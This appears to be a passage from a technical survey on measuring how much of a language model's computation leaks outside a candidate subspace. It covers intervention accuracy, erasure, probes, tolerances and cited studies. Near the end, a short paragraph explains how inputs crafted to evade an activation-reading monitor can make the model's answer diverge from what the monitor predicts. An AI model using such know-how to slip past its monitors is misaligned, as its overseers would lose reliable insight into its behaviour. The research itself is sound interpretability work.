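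The hint could be recovered from the activations with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97. In the model with the largest effect, intervening along the recovered direction changed the explanation process more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, which contain no information about the hint, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent effect came from the fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the use of the hint is "not established", because the model might use it through another direction or a nonlinear encoding. Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how much each erasure changes the activations, since erasing two directions of equal length can change them by very different amounts.

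*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses similar controls, comparing each erasure with a random subspace of the same dimension and with an eraser fitted after shuffling the pairs of recordings and labels. Du and colleagues removed the shared sentiment direction, then erased the directions that encode tone and audience from what remained. This left 46% to 64% of the tone and audience signal, compared with at least 97% for shuffled labels and nearly 100% for random directions. The effect is therefore much more specific to the erased directions than the effect for the expert's hint.

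Researchers also need to check what else an erasure removes. *MANCE* (2026) erases one of 40 attributes from representations of face images, then tests the five attributes least correlated with it and the five most correlated. The most correlated attributes are the harder test, because an eraser that removes everything associated with the target can still leave unrelated attributes intact.

### Information the network does not use

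The main objection to all these measures is that a network may contain information without using it. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model had to retrieve a value and gave the wrong answer. A linear probe on the model's final layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them separately by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The two rankings had only about 12% of their features in common. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Most of what a probe finds in a complement could therefore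 be irrelevant to the output.

Finding no information about a variable in the complement doesn't show that the complement can be ignored. In the exclusive-or example, R contains no information about C but still helps to determine it. Belrose and colleagues point out that a model can't use a concept unless its hidden states have mutual information with it, but this condition applies to the hidden state as a whole, not to each part of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that represent the objects, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer although probes recovered little about the count.

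Defenders of information measures can reply that unused information may matter on other inputs. An intervention only shows that the network did not use R on the prompts tested. Suppose the small network computed z = 2s + gr, where g is 0 on every prompt in the test set and 3 on some other kind of prompt. Swapping or ablating r on the test set would leave z unchanged, and S would have a perfect score. On the other prompts, r would outweigh s, and swapping s alone would no longer flip the answer. A probe would have found the copy in r on the test set, because r contains the full bit about the input whatever the value of g.

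## How the scores change with the prompt distribution

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over pairs of inputs, and the share of the effect, the fraction of loss recovered and the information in the complement are also averages over inputs. The researcher chooses these inputs, so each score depends on that choice, unlike the strict definition of screening off. The same subspace in the same network can pass on one set of inputs and fail on another.

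### The small network with a larger complement

The small network computes z = 2s + 0.5r and answers with the sign of z. So far both activations, s and r, have equalled the input. Suppose that on a second kind of input, perhaps longer prompts, r is five times as large as s, so input +1 gives (s, r) = (1, 5) and input −1 gives (−1, −5). The weights are the same, S is still the s axis, and the network still answers every input correctly. But copying s from input −1 into input +1 now gives z = −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer stays positive.

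| Measure | r = s | r = 5s |
|---|---|---|
| IIA, on pairs with different answers | 100% | 0% |
| S's share of the effect on z | 80% | 44% |
| Loss recovered by S, with r set to zero | 92% | 83% |
| Loss recovered by R, with s set to zero | 36% | 90% |
| Erasure ratio, with s and r drawn independently | 99% | 68% |
| Information in r about the input's sign | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(If we also count pairs with the same answer, IIA falls from 100% to 50%.)

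The swap stops working once |r| exceeds 4, where S's share of the effect, 4/(4 + |r|), falls below one half. Swapping s moves z by 4 on both kinds of input, so S's share falls only because R contributes more. The loss recovered by S hardly changes, since z = 2 is still a fairly confident answer when no other contribution offsets it. A probe for the input's sign would show no difference.

A test set that mixes the two kinds of input gives scores in between. If one input in ten has r = 5s, IIA is 90% and S's share of the effect is 74%. IIA depends only on the base inputs here, because the swap leaves R at its base value and s is the same size on both kinds of input. A test that used inputs with r = 5s only as sources would still give an IIA of 100%.

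### A complement that acts as a switch

In the shifted network R always had some effect, which a graded measure could have picked up on the original inputs. A complement that acts as a switch may show none. Suppose a network judges proposed answers to questions, s is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and

z = 2s(1 − 2r),

where r is 0 when the prompt asks "Is this correct?" and 1 when it asks "Is this incorrect?". The network replies "yes" if z is positive. The switch r reverses the reply, as it should.

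If no test prompt contains the negated question, r is always 0. Swapping s then flips every reply as predicted, swapping r between test prompts changes nothing, and keeping S while replacing r by its mean recovers 100% of the loss. Setting r to 1 still reverses every reply, but no measure computed from these prompts alone can detect this effect. A probe could find an unused copy of the variable, but it can't find any information in r here because r is constant.

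Adding negated questions doesn't necessarily lower IIA. A program that returns "yes" for every correct answer will fail on them. But a program with a second variable for the negation predicts the right reply after every swap of s, because both the program and the network take the negation from the base. Seeing the influence of r requires copying the complement between negated and ordinary questions. Whether that influence counts as leakage depends on the program, which may be designed to assign the negation to R.

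### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran an early test of this problem on small transformers that they trained on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, the second layer has to find the most recent one still open, which it does by comparing a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions along which the vectors varied most. This amounts to keeping S and removing R, with S chosen by variance.

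With four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more than ten levels deep, the simplified model missed cases at levels 11 and 12 that the original got right, even with eight directions. The retained directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's level is odd or even. Removing the finer detail did little harm on familiar strings because it accounts for little of the variance on them.

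A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to its best match, the simplified model was faithful to the original on every test except deep nesting, where it performed slightly better. They hadn't fitted this change to any data, so a narrow sample can't explain the mismatch. Attention to other positions evidently interfered with the right answer on deeply nested strings.

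Models trained to predict the next character of Java functions showed a similar gap. Reducing the dimensions of an attention head's keys and queries preserved more predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, although deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and larger for names that had occurred earlier in the function, so an average over all characters would have hidden most of it. For these repeated names, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

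### New items and new templates

The bracket experiment separates two kinds of data that papers often call "held-out". Held-out items put new brackets in a familiar pattern, while held-out templates use a new pattern. For a subspace that encodes a city's continent, replacing Paris with Lima in the same sentence gives a held-out item, and changing the sentence too gives a held-out template. Held-out items mainly test whether the subspace is overfitted to particular examples, because much of the complement may stay nearly constant until the template changes.

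Wu and colleagues had found subspaces in Alpaca on a task that asked whether a price lay within a given range. They kept these learned subspaces fixed and tested them on new prompt templates. The table gives the highest IIA over the layers and positions they tried.

| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Training range, $5.49 to $8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New range, $2.51 to $5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
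| Original prompts, program with both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant text added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

IIA stays close to the model's own accuracy in every row, so any effect these changes had on the complement seldom overrode the swap. In a network of the same design with random weights, Boundless DAS found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most frequent answer. Their IIA dropped to 0% on the new prompts, which showed that the earlier scores were accidental.

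Filtering the prompts also affects the score. The highest IIA was 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that it got wrong. Alpaca probably uses much the same mechanism when it fails, because 0.71 is far above its accuracy on those prompts, which is zero by construction. But keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly, as many benchmarks do, may remove some of the inputs on which the complement interferes.

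A wide range of prompt templates can still omit a change that lowers the score. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, fitted a linear readout to activations from language models that were judging whether a proposed answer was correct. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). A readout fitted on yes/no questions worked nearly as well when the model had to reply with letters or a full sentence. Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", which reversed the meaning of "yes".

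To repair the readout, Jang and colleagues compared activations for the same answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in about eight dimensions, and removing the readout's component in this "expression subspace" raised its score on the negated question to 0.802. A readout fitted directly on that question reached 0.805. The expression subspace carried over to new wordings with small losses. When they estimated it on three wordings and applied it to two others, the median score on the negated question was 0.788, compared with 0.811 when they estimated it on the wordings they tested. On an unrelated family of instructions, the repaired readout averaged 0.792, up from 0.652 for the original. These figures measure what a linear readout can recover, so they don't show that the models use the same directions under every wording.

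### Failures with an identifiable cause

A mediocre IIA may average near-perfect success on one kind of input with regular failure on another. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found a clear case in a four-layer transformer that completes multiplication facts such as "pa = f". Each letter stands for an element of a finite group, and the assignment changes with every sequence, so the network has to work out the products from earlier facts in the sequence. One way is to eliminate answers that can't be right. If "pa = f" has already appeared, then p times any other letter can't be f, because different elements have different products with p.

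Todd and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional subspace to carry the set of eliminated letters. Its IIA levelled off at about 75%, even after extended training. In 99.9% of the failed pairs, either one of the sequences ended in a question involving the identity element (the element that leaves others unchanged, like 1 in ordinary multiplication), or the answer predicted after the swap would have turned the question into one that did. When such pairs were excluded, a newly trained subspace quickly reached near-perfect accuracy. About 71% of the held-out questions don't involve the identity, which is close to the first subspace's 75%. Without this breakdown, a researcher might have taken the 75% to mean that a good deal of the information leaks through the complement.

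The network uses a different method for identity questions, in which one attention head favours both letters in the question and another suppresses the identity, leaving the right answer. A single direction acts something like a switch between the two methods. Adding it to the output of the last attention layer, where the elimination subspace also lies, made the network answer with one of the question's own letters in 99.2% of 5,000 sequences that didn't involve the identity. If this direction lies mostly outside the elimination subspace, the subspace screens off the rest of the layer only while the switch is off.

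A low score on held-out data shows a failure to generalise only if the subspace scored well on the original inputs. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in additions by two versions of Olmo-3-7B from different stages of its training. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions. Swapping them gave the predicted sum on only 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one. But the scores were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the pairs that Dalton used to choose between candidate subspaces, so the search itself had failed. One possible reason is that the carry is spread over several positions.

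### Finding the inputs on which a description holds

Todd and colleagues found the cause by inspecting failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this inspection into a general procedure:

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly, and choose a subspace (or a whole activation) with an intermediate IIA.
2. Treat each input as a point in a graph. Link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the answers that the program predicts.
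3. Look for a large set of inputs that are almost all linked to one another. A set in which every pair is linked is called a clique. Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, so the procedure grows sets greedily from the best-connected inputs and accepts a set, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Remove that bucket, repeat the search if necessary, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

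Li and colleagues first applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(a and b) or c" from three true-or-false conditions. At an early site, a one-dimensional subspace for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. In the bucket where the description worked, "a and b" was false on nearly every input, so the answer was simply c. The subspace evidently carried c rather than the whole answer. If it carries only c, a swap fails when "a and b" differs between the two inputs and c is false in the source. If the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, this happens with probability 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16, so IIA should be about 81%, close to the measured 78%. Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the program as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full formula.

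A second test used prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. It tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the successful bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last. A classifier based on the model's internal features selected new inputs on which IIA was 98%. The swap copied the whole activation at the last token position, so no complement remained at that site to leak. The description failed in the middle of the list either because the position hypothesis was wrong there or because information took another path.

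A high IIA within one group of inputs can be weak evidence that a subspace carries the intended variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace trained to carry a city's language had a held-out IIA of 14.3%, yet the procedure found English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups with an IIA of about 98%. When both cities have the same language, the program predicts no change, so a subspace with no influence on the output would also score well.

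This can easily happen in the small network. Two inputs of the same sign are always linked, because they have the same s, but two inputs of opposite sign are linked only if both have r = s. If most inputs have r = s, those inputs form the largest clique, and the procedure identifies where the swap works. If most have r = 5s, the largest clique contains all the inputs of one sign, and no swap within it has any effect. Reporting the number of pairs in each bucket for which the swap should change the answer would distinguish the two cases.

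Once researchers know which inputs a description fails on, they can use a different description for those inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, build a combined program that chooses its internal variables according to the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tried programs that keep the numbers separate, add two of them first, or add all three at once. Up to layer 4, 256-dimensional subspaces carried each number separately with high IIA. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be found. Between those layers, every program except the one with the complete sum had an intermediate score, and the program that started by adding the first two numbers scored higher than those that started with another pair.

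Pîslar and colleagues infer that the model holds different quantities for different inputs at these layers. An intermediate IIA could also arise from a complement that interferes on some pairs, so the inference depends on whether assigning programs to inputs improves the fit. Their combined program may also assign no internal variable to an input, in which case that input can't count against it. They therefore report both faithfulness, measured by IIA, and strength, the number of inputs to which the program assigns some internal structure, since 98% IIA on a tenth of the inputs is a much weaker result than 98% on all of them. On the addition task and a logic task, combined programs explained more inputs than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

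### Averages, worst cases and sampling error

The strict definition of screening off is a worst-case condition, because a single combination of s, r and r′ that changes the output violates it. An average score depends on how common such combinations are. If one input in a hundred has r = 5s, the small network has an average IIA of 99% and a worst-case IIA of 0%. In a language model, the score on the worst single pair is rarely useful, because almost any large test contains some failure. The lowest score among groups of prompts defined in advance, such as templates or languages, is more practical.

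The readout of Jang and colleagues had a mean score of 0.650 on negated questions across 14 combinations of model and dataset, but the individual scores varied widely. It scored 0.944 for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics but only 0.174 for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia, which means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones there.

A lower score in one group may also be due to chance. Dalton's 12.5% is 8 successes in 64 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 23%, so it doesn't differ reliably from the 9.4% on the earlier pairs. Pairs that share a prompt also aren't independent. Li and colleagues made about 131,000 pairs from 512 prompts, so one unusual prompt affects 511 pairs. An interval that treats the pairs as independent will be far too narrow. Resampling whole prompts is better, or whole templates if the question is how well a subspace carries over to new templates.

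Even when the drop is too large to be due to chance, the computation may still be the same. In the small network, the weights on s and r are 2 and 0.5 on both kinds of input, and only the size of r differs. Swapping s moves z by 4 in both cases, so reporting the raw effect alongside IIA would show that the effect of s is unchanged. In the network with the switch, the same change in s moves z in the opposite direction, so the network does use S differently.

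Fitting a new subspace to the failed inputs can help locate the problem but doesn't show which of these has happened. When r = 5s, swapping r alone flips the answer and swapping s alone does not, so a new search restricted to single activations would choose r. The network uses both activations in the same way throughout, but one could easily conclude from this result that it had moved the variable from s to r.

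### Building a test set in which the complement varies

The base inputs need the most care, since R comes from them. A researcher can list what the complement might carry, such as wording, length, language, position in the text, the form of the reply and whether the question contains a negation. Each should vary independently of the variable in S. If all the negated questions had wrong answers, for example, the effect of the negation would be hard to separate from the effect of the variable. Including combinations also helps, since a complement might interfere only in long prompts with a negation, for example.

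Varying the text doesn't guarantee that the activations vary. To check, one can compare the spread of h_R along many directions in the test set with its spread in a broad sample of ordinary text. If h_R varies widely along a direction in ordinary text but hardly at all in the test set, the test gives little evidence about that direction. This comparison would reveal the switch r if the broad sample contained negated questions. The size of the activations also matters, since in the small network any number of test inputs with |r| below 4 would give a perfect IIA.

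The companion test, which holds S fixed and swaps the complement R, should also use sources from other templates. Copying R from a negated question into an ordinary one would reveal the switch. Such swaps can create combinations that no real input produces, so a large effect should be checked on natural prompts that contain the same feature. Resampling should also draw on other templates, because the prompts that supply the random values determine which changes in R the test includes.

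Researchers should hold out at least some templates when choosing S, its dimension and the site. Each template should include enough pairs that call for a different answer. Researchers who discard prompts that the model gets wrong should report how many they discarded from each template. If they discard half of the negated questions, the rest may be those on which the complement did the least damage.

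## How much leakage is acceptable

In a trained language model, some influence or information nearly always remains outside the candidate subspace, so researchers have to decide how much to tolerate. If they accept any subspace that scores at least 90%, the result depends on which measure they use, even for the s axis of the small network, where z = 2s + 0.5r and both activations equal the input.

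| Measure | Score of the s axis | At least 90%? | Largest weight on r that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational erasure ratio | 0% | No | None |
| Encapsulation ratio | 73% | No | 0.17 |
| Share of the effect on z | 80% | No | 0.22 |
| Loss recovered, r set to zero | 92% | Yes | 0.72 |
| Loss recovered, r resampled | 95% | Yes | 1.15 |
| Erasure ratio, s and r drawn independently | 99% | Yes | 1.43 |
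| IIA | 100% | Yes | Just under 2 |

The last column shows how large the weight on r could become before the score dropped below 90%, with the weight on s kept at 2. This limit is a twelfth of the weight on s for the encapsulation ratio but almost equal to the weight on s for IIA, so nearly half of the effect could leak without IIA dropping below 90%.

The scores differ because they measure different things. The share of the effect counts units of z, IIA counts changed answers, and the loss measures confidence in the right answer. The other three count bits. Of these, the erasure ratio is barely affected by a weak influence, while the encapsulation ratio falls partly because the network is less certain when s and r disagree. The correlational erasure ratio depends only on r copying s, so it would be 0% even if the weight on r were zero.

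"Ten per cent leakage" is therefore ambiguous unless one names the scale. There is also no fixed conversion between the scales, because changing the weight on s would change how most of them compare.

### Tolerances in formal definitions

Under the exact definition of causal abstraction, a program describes a network only if the two agree after every permitted intervention. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) extended this definition to approximate descriptions, which they judged by the intervention with the largest discrepancy. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose a function that scores the agreement after one intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores. If this statistic exceeds a cut-off η, the program is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. IIA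 is the special case where agreement is 1 or 0 and the statistic is the average.

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the cut-off. In an example from the same theory, a program rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them, and the researcher compares its answer with the true sum, also rounded down to a multiple of ten. The program is right when the last digits add up to less than ten, and otherwise its answer is 10 too low. If all last digits are equally common, the average error is 4.5. With a tolerance of 5, the program would pass if the researcher used the average error but fail if they used the maximum.

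Guerner and colleagues set no value for the tolerance ε in their erasure criterion, and no single value would suit every concept. The activations of GPT-2 large contain 0.50 units of information about verb number but only 0.21 about one of the restaurant-review concepts. An ε of 0.1 would therefore let a fifth of the information about verb number leak, but nearly half of the information about the restaurant-review concept. The ratios they report avoid this problem by dividing by the total information.

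### Cut-offs in practice

Pîslar and colleagues point out that an IIA of 70% might mean that a description is mostly right or that it is completely misleading. They therefore report how many inputs a program can explain at cut-offs of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. On their logic task, which has 64 possible inputs, the best combination of programs explained 88% of inputs at the 100% cut-off, while no program explained more than half on its own. At 80%, each program explained all the inputs on its own, so a researcher who used only that cut-off would have seen no advantage in combining them.

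Du and colleagues set pass criteria for erasing tone and audience subspaces in their October 2026 study of sentiment. A layer passed if erasure weakened the tone or audience signal more than the random and shuffled-label controls did, and preserved at least 95% of the difference between positive and negative texts along the shared sentiment direction. A model passed if at least half of its layers passed and at least 95% of its layers met the second condition. All three models passed for both tone and audience.

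The 95% condition can't fail in this procedure. The tone and audience subspaces are constructed to be perpendicular to the shared direction, so removing them leaves the whole component along it. The comparison with the controls can fail, but it sets no minimum size for the effect. Mistral passed for audience even though a median of 64% of the signal remained. The rule therefore tests whether a subspace is specific to tone or audience, but doesn't limit how much of the signal lies outside it.

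Confidence intervals can replace a cut-off on the score itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute an excess to the training objective only if the 95% interval for a subspace's share of the whole-state effect lies entirely above 1. This rule is reasonable for detecting an excess, but an interval that contains 1 doesn't show that leakage is small, because a handful of noisy prompts will produce such an interval for almost any subspace. The whole interval has to lie inside the tolerance to show that. With a very large sample, even 0.1% leakage becomes statistically significant. The tolerance should therefore come from the purpose of the study, and the sample size from the precision needed to test it.

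### Testing a hypothesised mechanism

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits, which are sets of connections between a network's components. The complement of a circuit is all the other connections, so the tests carry over to subspaces with little change. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit alone should outperform the full model about half the time. With the tolerance they used, anything between 40% and 60% is acceptable.
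- Independence: when the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researcher has added to it. The required margin is that it matter more than at least 90% of such removals.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse. The one for continuing a repeated sequence passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification and for choosing a later year than the one given passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object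 circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit without making either less faithful.

The equivalence and independence tests assume the ideal holds unless the data contradict it, so a circuit can pass because the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The small network also shows that neither test measures the amount of leakage. Keeping s and setting r to zero lowers the score for the right answer from 2.5 to 2 on every input. The intact network therefore scores higher in every comparison, and S fails the equivalence test even though it recovers 92% of the loss. Removing s instead lowers the score to 0.5 on every input. The scores with and without s are both constant, which makes them trivially independent, so S passes the independence test even though r alone still gives the right answer every time.

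Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit is sufficient in this sense if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at a significance level of 5%. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the full model's connections. This is good evidence that the two circuits capture something real, despite the failures on the strict tests.

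The random alternatives determine how strict the comparison is. In the small network, about a third of all directions carry a share of the effect closer to 100% than the s axis does, so the s axis would fail at the 90% level. At a site with thousands of dimensions, a random direction carries almost none of the effect, so nearly any trained direction would pass.

Random comparisons can also go wrong when they involve removal. Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect-object and later-year tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with key words changed. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

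### Curves and equivalent compute

Researchers can avoid a single cut-off by plotting leakage against the dimension of S and letting readers apply their own. Du and colleagues' results show why this is useful. For each model, they averaged the sentiment differences for four tones and, separately, for four audiences, after removing the shared direction. Two dimensions captured between 90.1% and 94.8% of the variation among the four averages, and three always capture all of it. A 90% rule would therefore select two dimensions in all six cases, and a 95% rule would select three. Neither rule would show that the third dimension's contribution is small but not negligible, as the full set of numbers does.

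Lost performance can also be expressed in a more familiar unit, such as pretraining compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced an activation in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. This avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activation to zero, but the resulting loss was still what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

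The conversion relies on a scaling law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that more compute cannot lower. If the intact model has loss L_intact and the model with only S kept has loss L_S, the equivalent share of compute is

((L_S − c) / (L_intact − c))^(1/b).

With b = −0.05, for example, a 12% rise in the loss above the floor corresponds to losing 90% of the compute. Suppose the loss above the floor is 1.5 and setting the activation to zero raises the loss by 10. A reconstruction that recovers 98.2% of that increase still raises the loss by 0.18, which is 12% of 1.5. These values are illustrative, but they show how both of Gao and colleagues' figures can describe the same reconstruction when zeroing the activation raises the loss so much.

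This measure suits a description meant to cover nearly everything at a site, but not a subspace for one variable. Keeping only a subspace for the subject's grammatical number would ruin a model's predictions on ordinary text, even if the subspace captured that variable perfectly. The measure also requires a scaling law for the same family of models, which many researchers don't have. Later studies of sparse autoencoders, including *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still use the fraction of loss recovered.

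### How leakage compounds

A tolerance that seems strict for one site can be loose for an explanation with many steps. Suppose an explanation follows a variable through ten successive subspaces, each of which passes on 95% of the effect that reaches it. If the losses multiply, the explanation accounts for

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or 60% of the effect. To account for 90% after ten steps, each step would have to keep about 99%. Subspaces like the s axis, which keep 80%, would leave only 11%. Excess effects compound too, so ten steps that each overshoot by 8% would more than double the effect.

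Losses at successive steps do not necessarily multiply. What leaks at one layer may return to the candidate subspace at a later one, and a step that reduces its input to a yes or no would completely restore a weakened signal. With IIA, the result depends on whether the steps fail on the same inputs. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, all ten succeed on 95% if the failures coincide, on 60% if they are independent, and on 50% if they never overlap. Intervening on the whole chain at once is therefore safer than multiplying separate scores. Ji and colleagues did something similar when they restricted 24 components of Pythia-1B simultaneously and kept 76.3% of the model's preference. If the losses multiplied, that figure would correspond to each component keeping 98.9% on average.

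### Rare but large errors

Errors can also concentrate on a few inputs. Suppose keeping only S raises the average loss by 0.01, while ablating everything raises it by 5, so the fraction recovered is 99.8%. If the increase is the same on every token, the probability of each correct token falls by about 1%, which hardly matters. But an increase of 10 on one token in a thousand and none on the rest gives the same average, and the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000 in those cases.

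A test set of ordinary size can easily miss such cases. If a swap succeeds on all of 100 independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3%. If the 100 pairs are 50 pairs and their reversals, and a pair that fails in one direction tends to fail in the other, the limit is nearly 6%. If a type of failure affects one input in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A researcher who sets a tolerance for the average should therefore also set a limit for the worst group of inputs, or at least state how rare a failure the test could have detected.

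### Different uses need different tolerances

When explaining a behaviour, a moderate leak may be acceptable if the researcher reports its size and claims no more than the evidence supports. The s axis's 80% share of the effect justifies saying that the network relies mainly on s, but not that it ignores r. IIA is less informative here because it can't distinguish these two claims.

Edits that push a model towards a behaviour can tolerate more leakage, because they need only enough influence to change the output. Du and colleagues steered the tone of Llama's writing by adding a direction for the desired tone at one layer. In 608 blind comparisons with four kinds of control, a language model judge chose the steered text 92.8% of the time. The steered text kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. Adding a single direction was enough to steer the tone, although the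 differences between tones span three dimensions.

Removing a behaviour is much harder, since what remains in the complement may be enough to sustain it. In the small network, any positive weight on r, however small, would keep every answer correct after s is set to zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a related concern that an edit trained to remove harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use, and leave the normal route in place. They have not tested this, and they measured swaps between inputs rather than edits. Anyone who makes such an edit should at least search the complement for another subspace that restores the behaviour.

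For monitoring, the relevant tolerance is a limit on how far the complement can push the output on any input the monitor might face, including unusual ones, so average leakage is a poor guide. Suppose a monitor reads s to predict the small network's answer. An input with s = −1 and r = 5 gives z = 0.5, so the monitor predicts −1 but the network answers +1. The monitor is reliable only if r's contribution never outweighs that of s. Inputs designed to evade the monitor are the hardest case, because they need not resemble anything in the test set.

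### Useful approximation or second mechanism

Some leakage may be a normal result of simplification. Beckers and colleagues compare approximate causal models with the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for predicting and controlling them. They argue that nearly all scientific models are approximate in this way. On this view, a 10% leak alone would not be a reason to reject a subspace.

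The opposing view is that the remainder may be a mechanism in its own right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. A high score for S can establish behavioural faithfulness without establishing explanatory faithfulness. In the sentiment study, for example, what lay outside the shared direction had its own structure, varying with tone and audience. Discarding it as noise would have been a mistake, even though the shared direction is real.

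The size of the leak can't settle this disagreement, because a 10% leak could come from approximation error or from a second mechanism. It is more useful to ask whether one can predict where the description fails. The ideal gas law remains useful partly because physicists know that it is least accurate at high pressures and low temperatures. Todd and colleagues found that almost all the failures of their trained elimination subspace involved the identity element, which led them to a second method in the network. If failures follow such a pattern, the researcher should describe the second mechanism or restrict the claim to the inputs where S suffices. If they remain small and unpredictable after a serious search, it is reasonable to treat them as approximation error.

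### A worked report

The report below uses Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements for Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews, at the position of the adjective ("sweet" in their example). It adds a tolerance, which a researcher would have to choose before seeing the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One direction at the adjective in layer 8 carries the effect that passes through this site |
| Measure | Change in the log odds of "terrible" over "great" after swapping the direction: 0.53 of the total effect |
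| Reference | Whole-state patching at the same site, in its best context: 0.54 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.57) |
| Inputs | 100 test pairs from one set of review templates: 50 pairs and their reversals |
| Dimension | 1 of 896, trained by DAS with cross-entropy; average of three runs |
| Ratio to reference | 0.97 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.04) |
| With attention frozen | 0.44, so 17% of the direction's effect depends on changed attention weights |
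| Tolerance | 15% in either direction, for an explanation of how the model handles these reviews |
| Result | Within tolerance on these inputs |

The result is positive because the whole interval lies between 0.85 and 1.15. With a tolerance of 5%, the same data would be inconclusive, because the interval includes values on both sides of the lower limit, 0.95. If the estimate stayed at 0.97, the researcher would need an interval about three and a half times narrower for a positive result, which would take roughly 1,200 test pairs instead of 100. For a claim about movie reviews in general, the researcher should also draw those pairs from new templates and calculate the interval by resampling whole templates.
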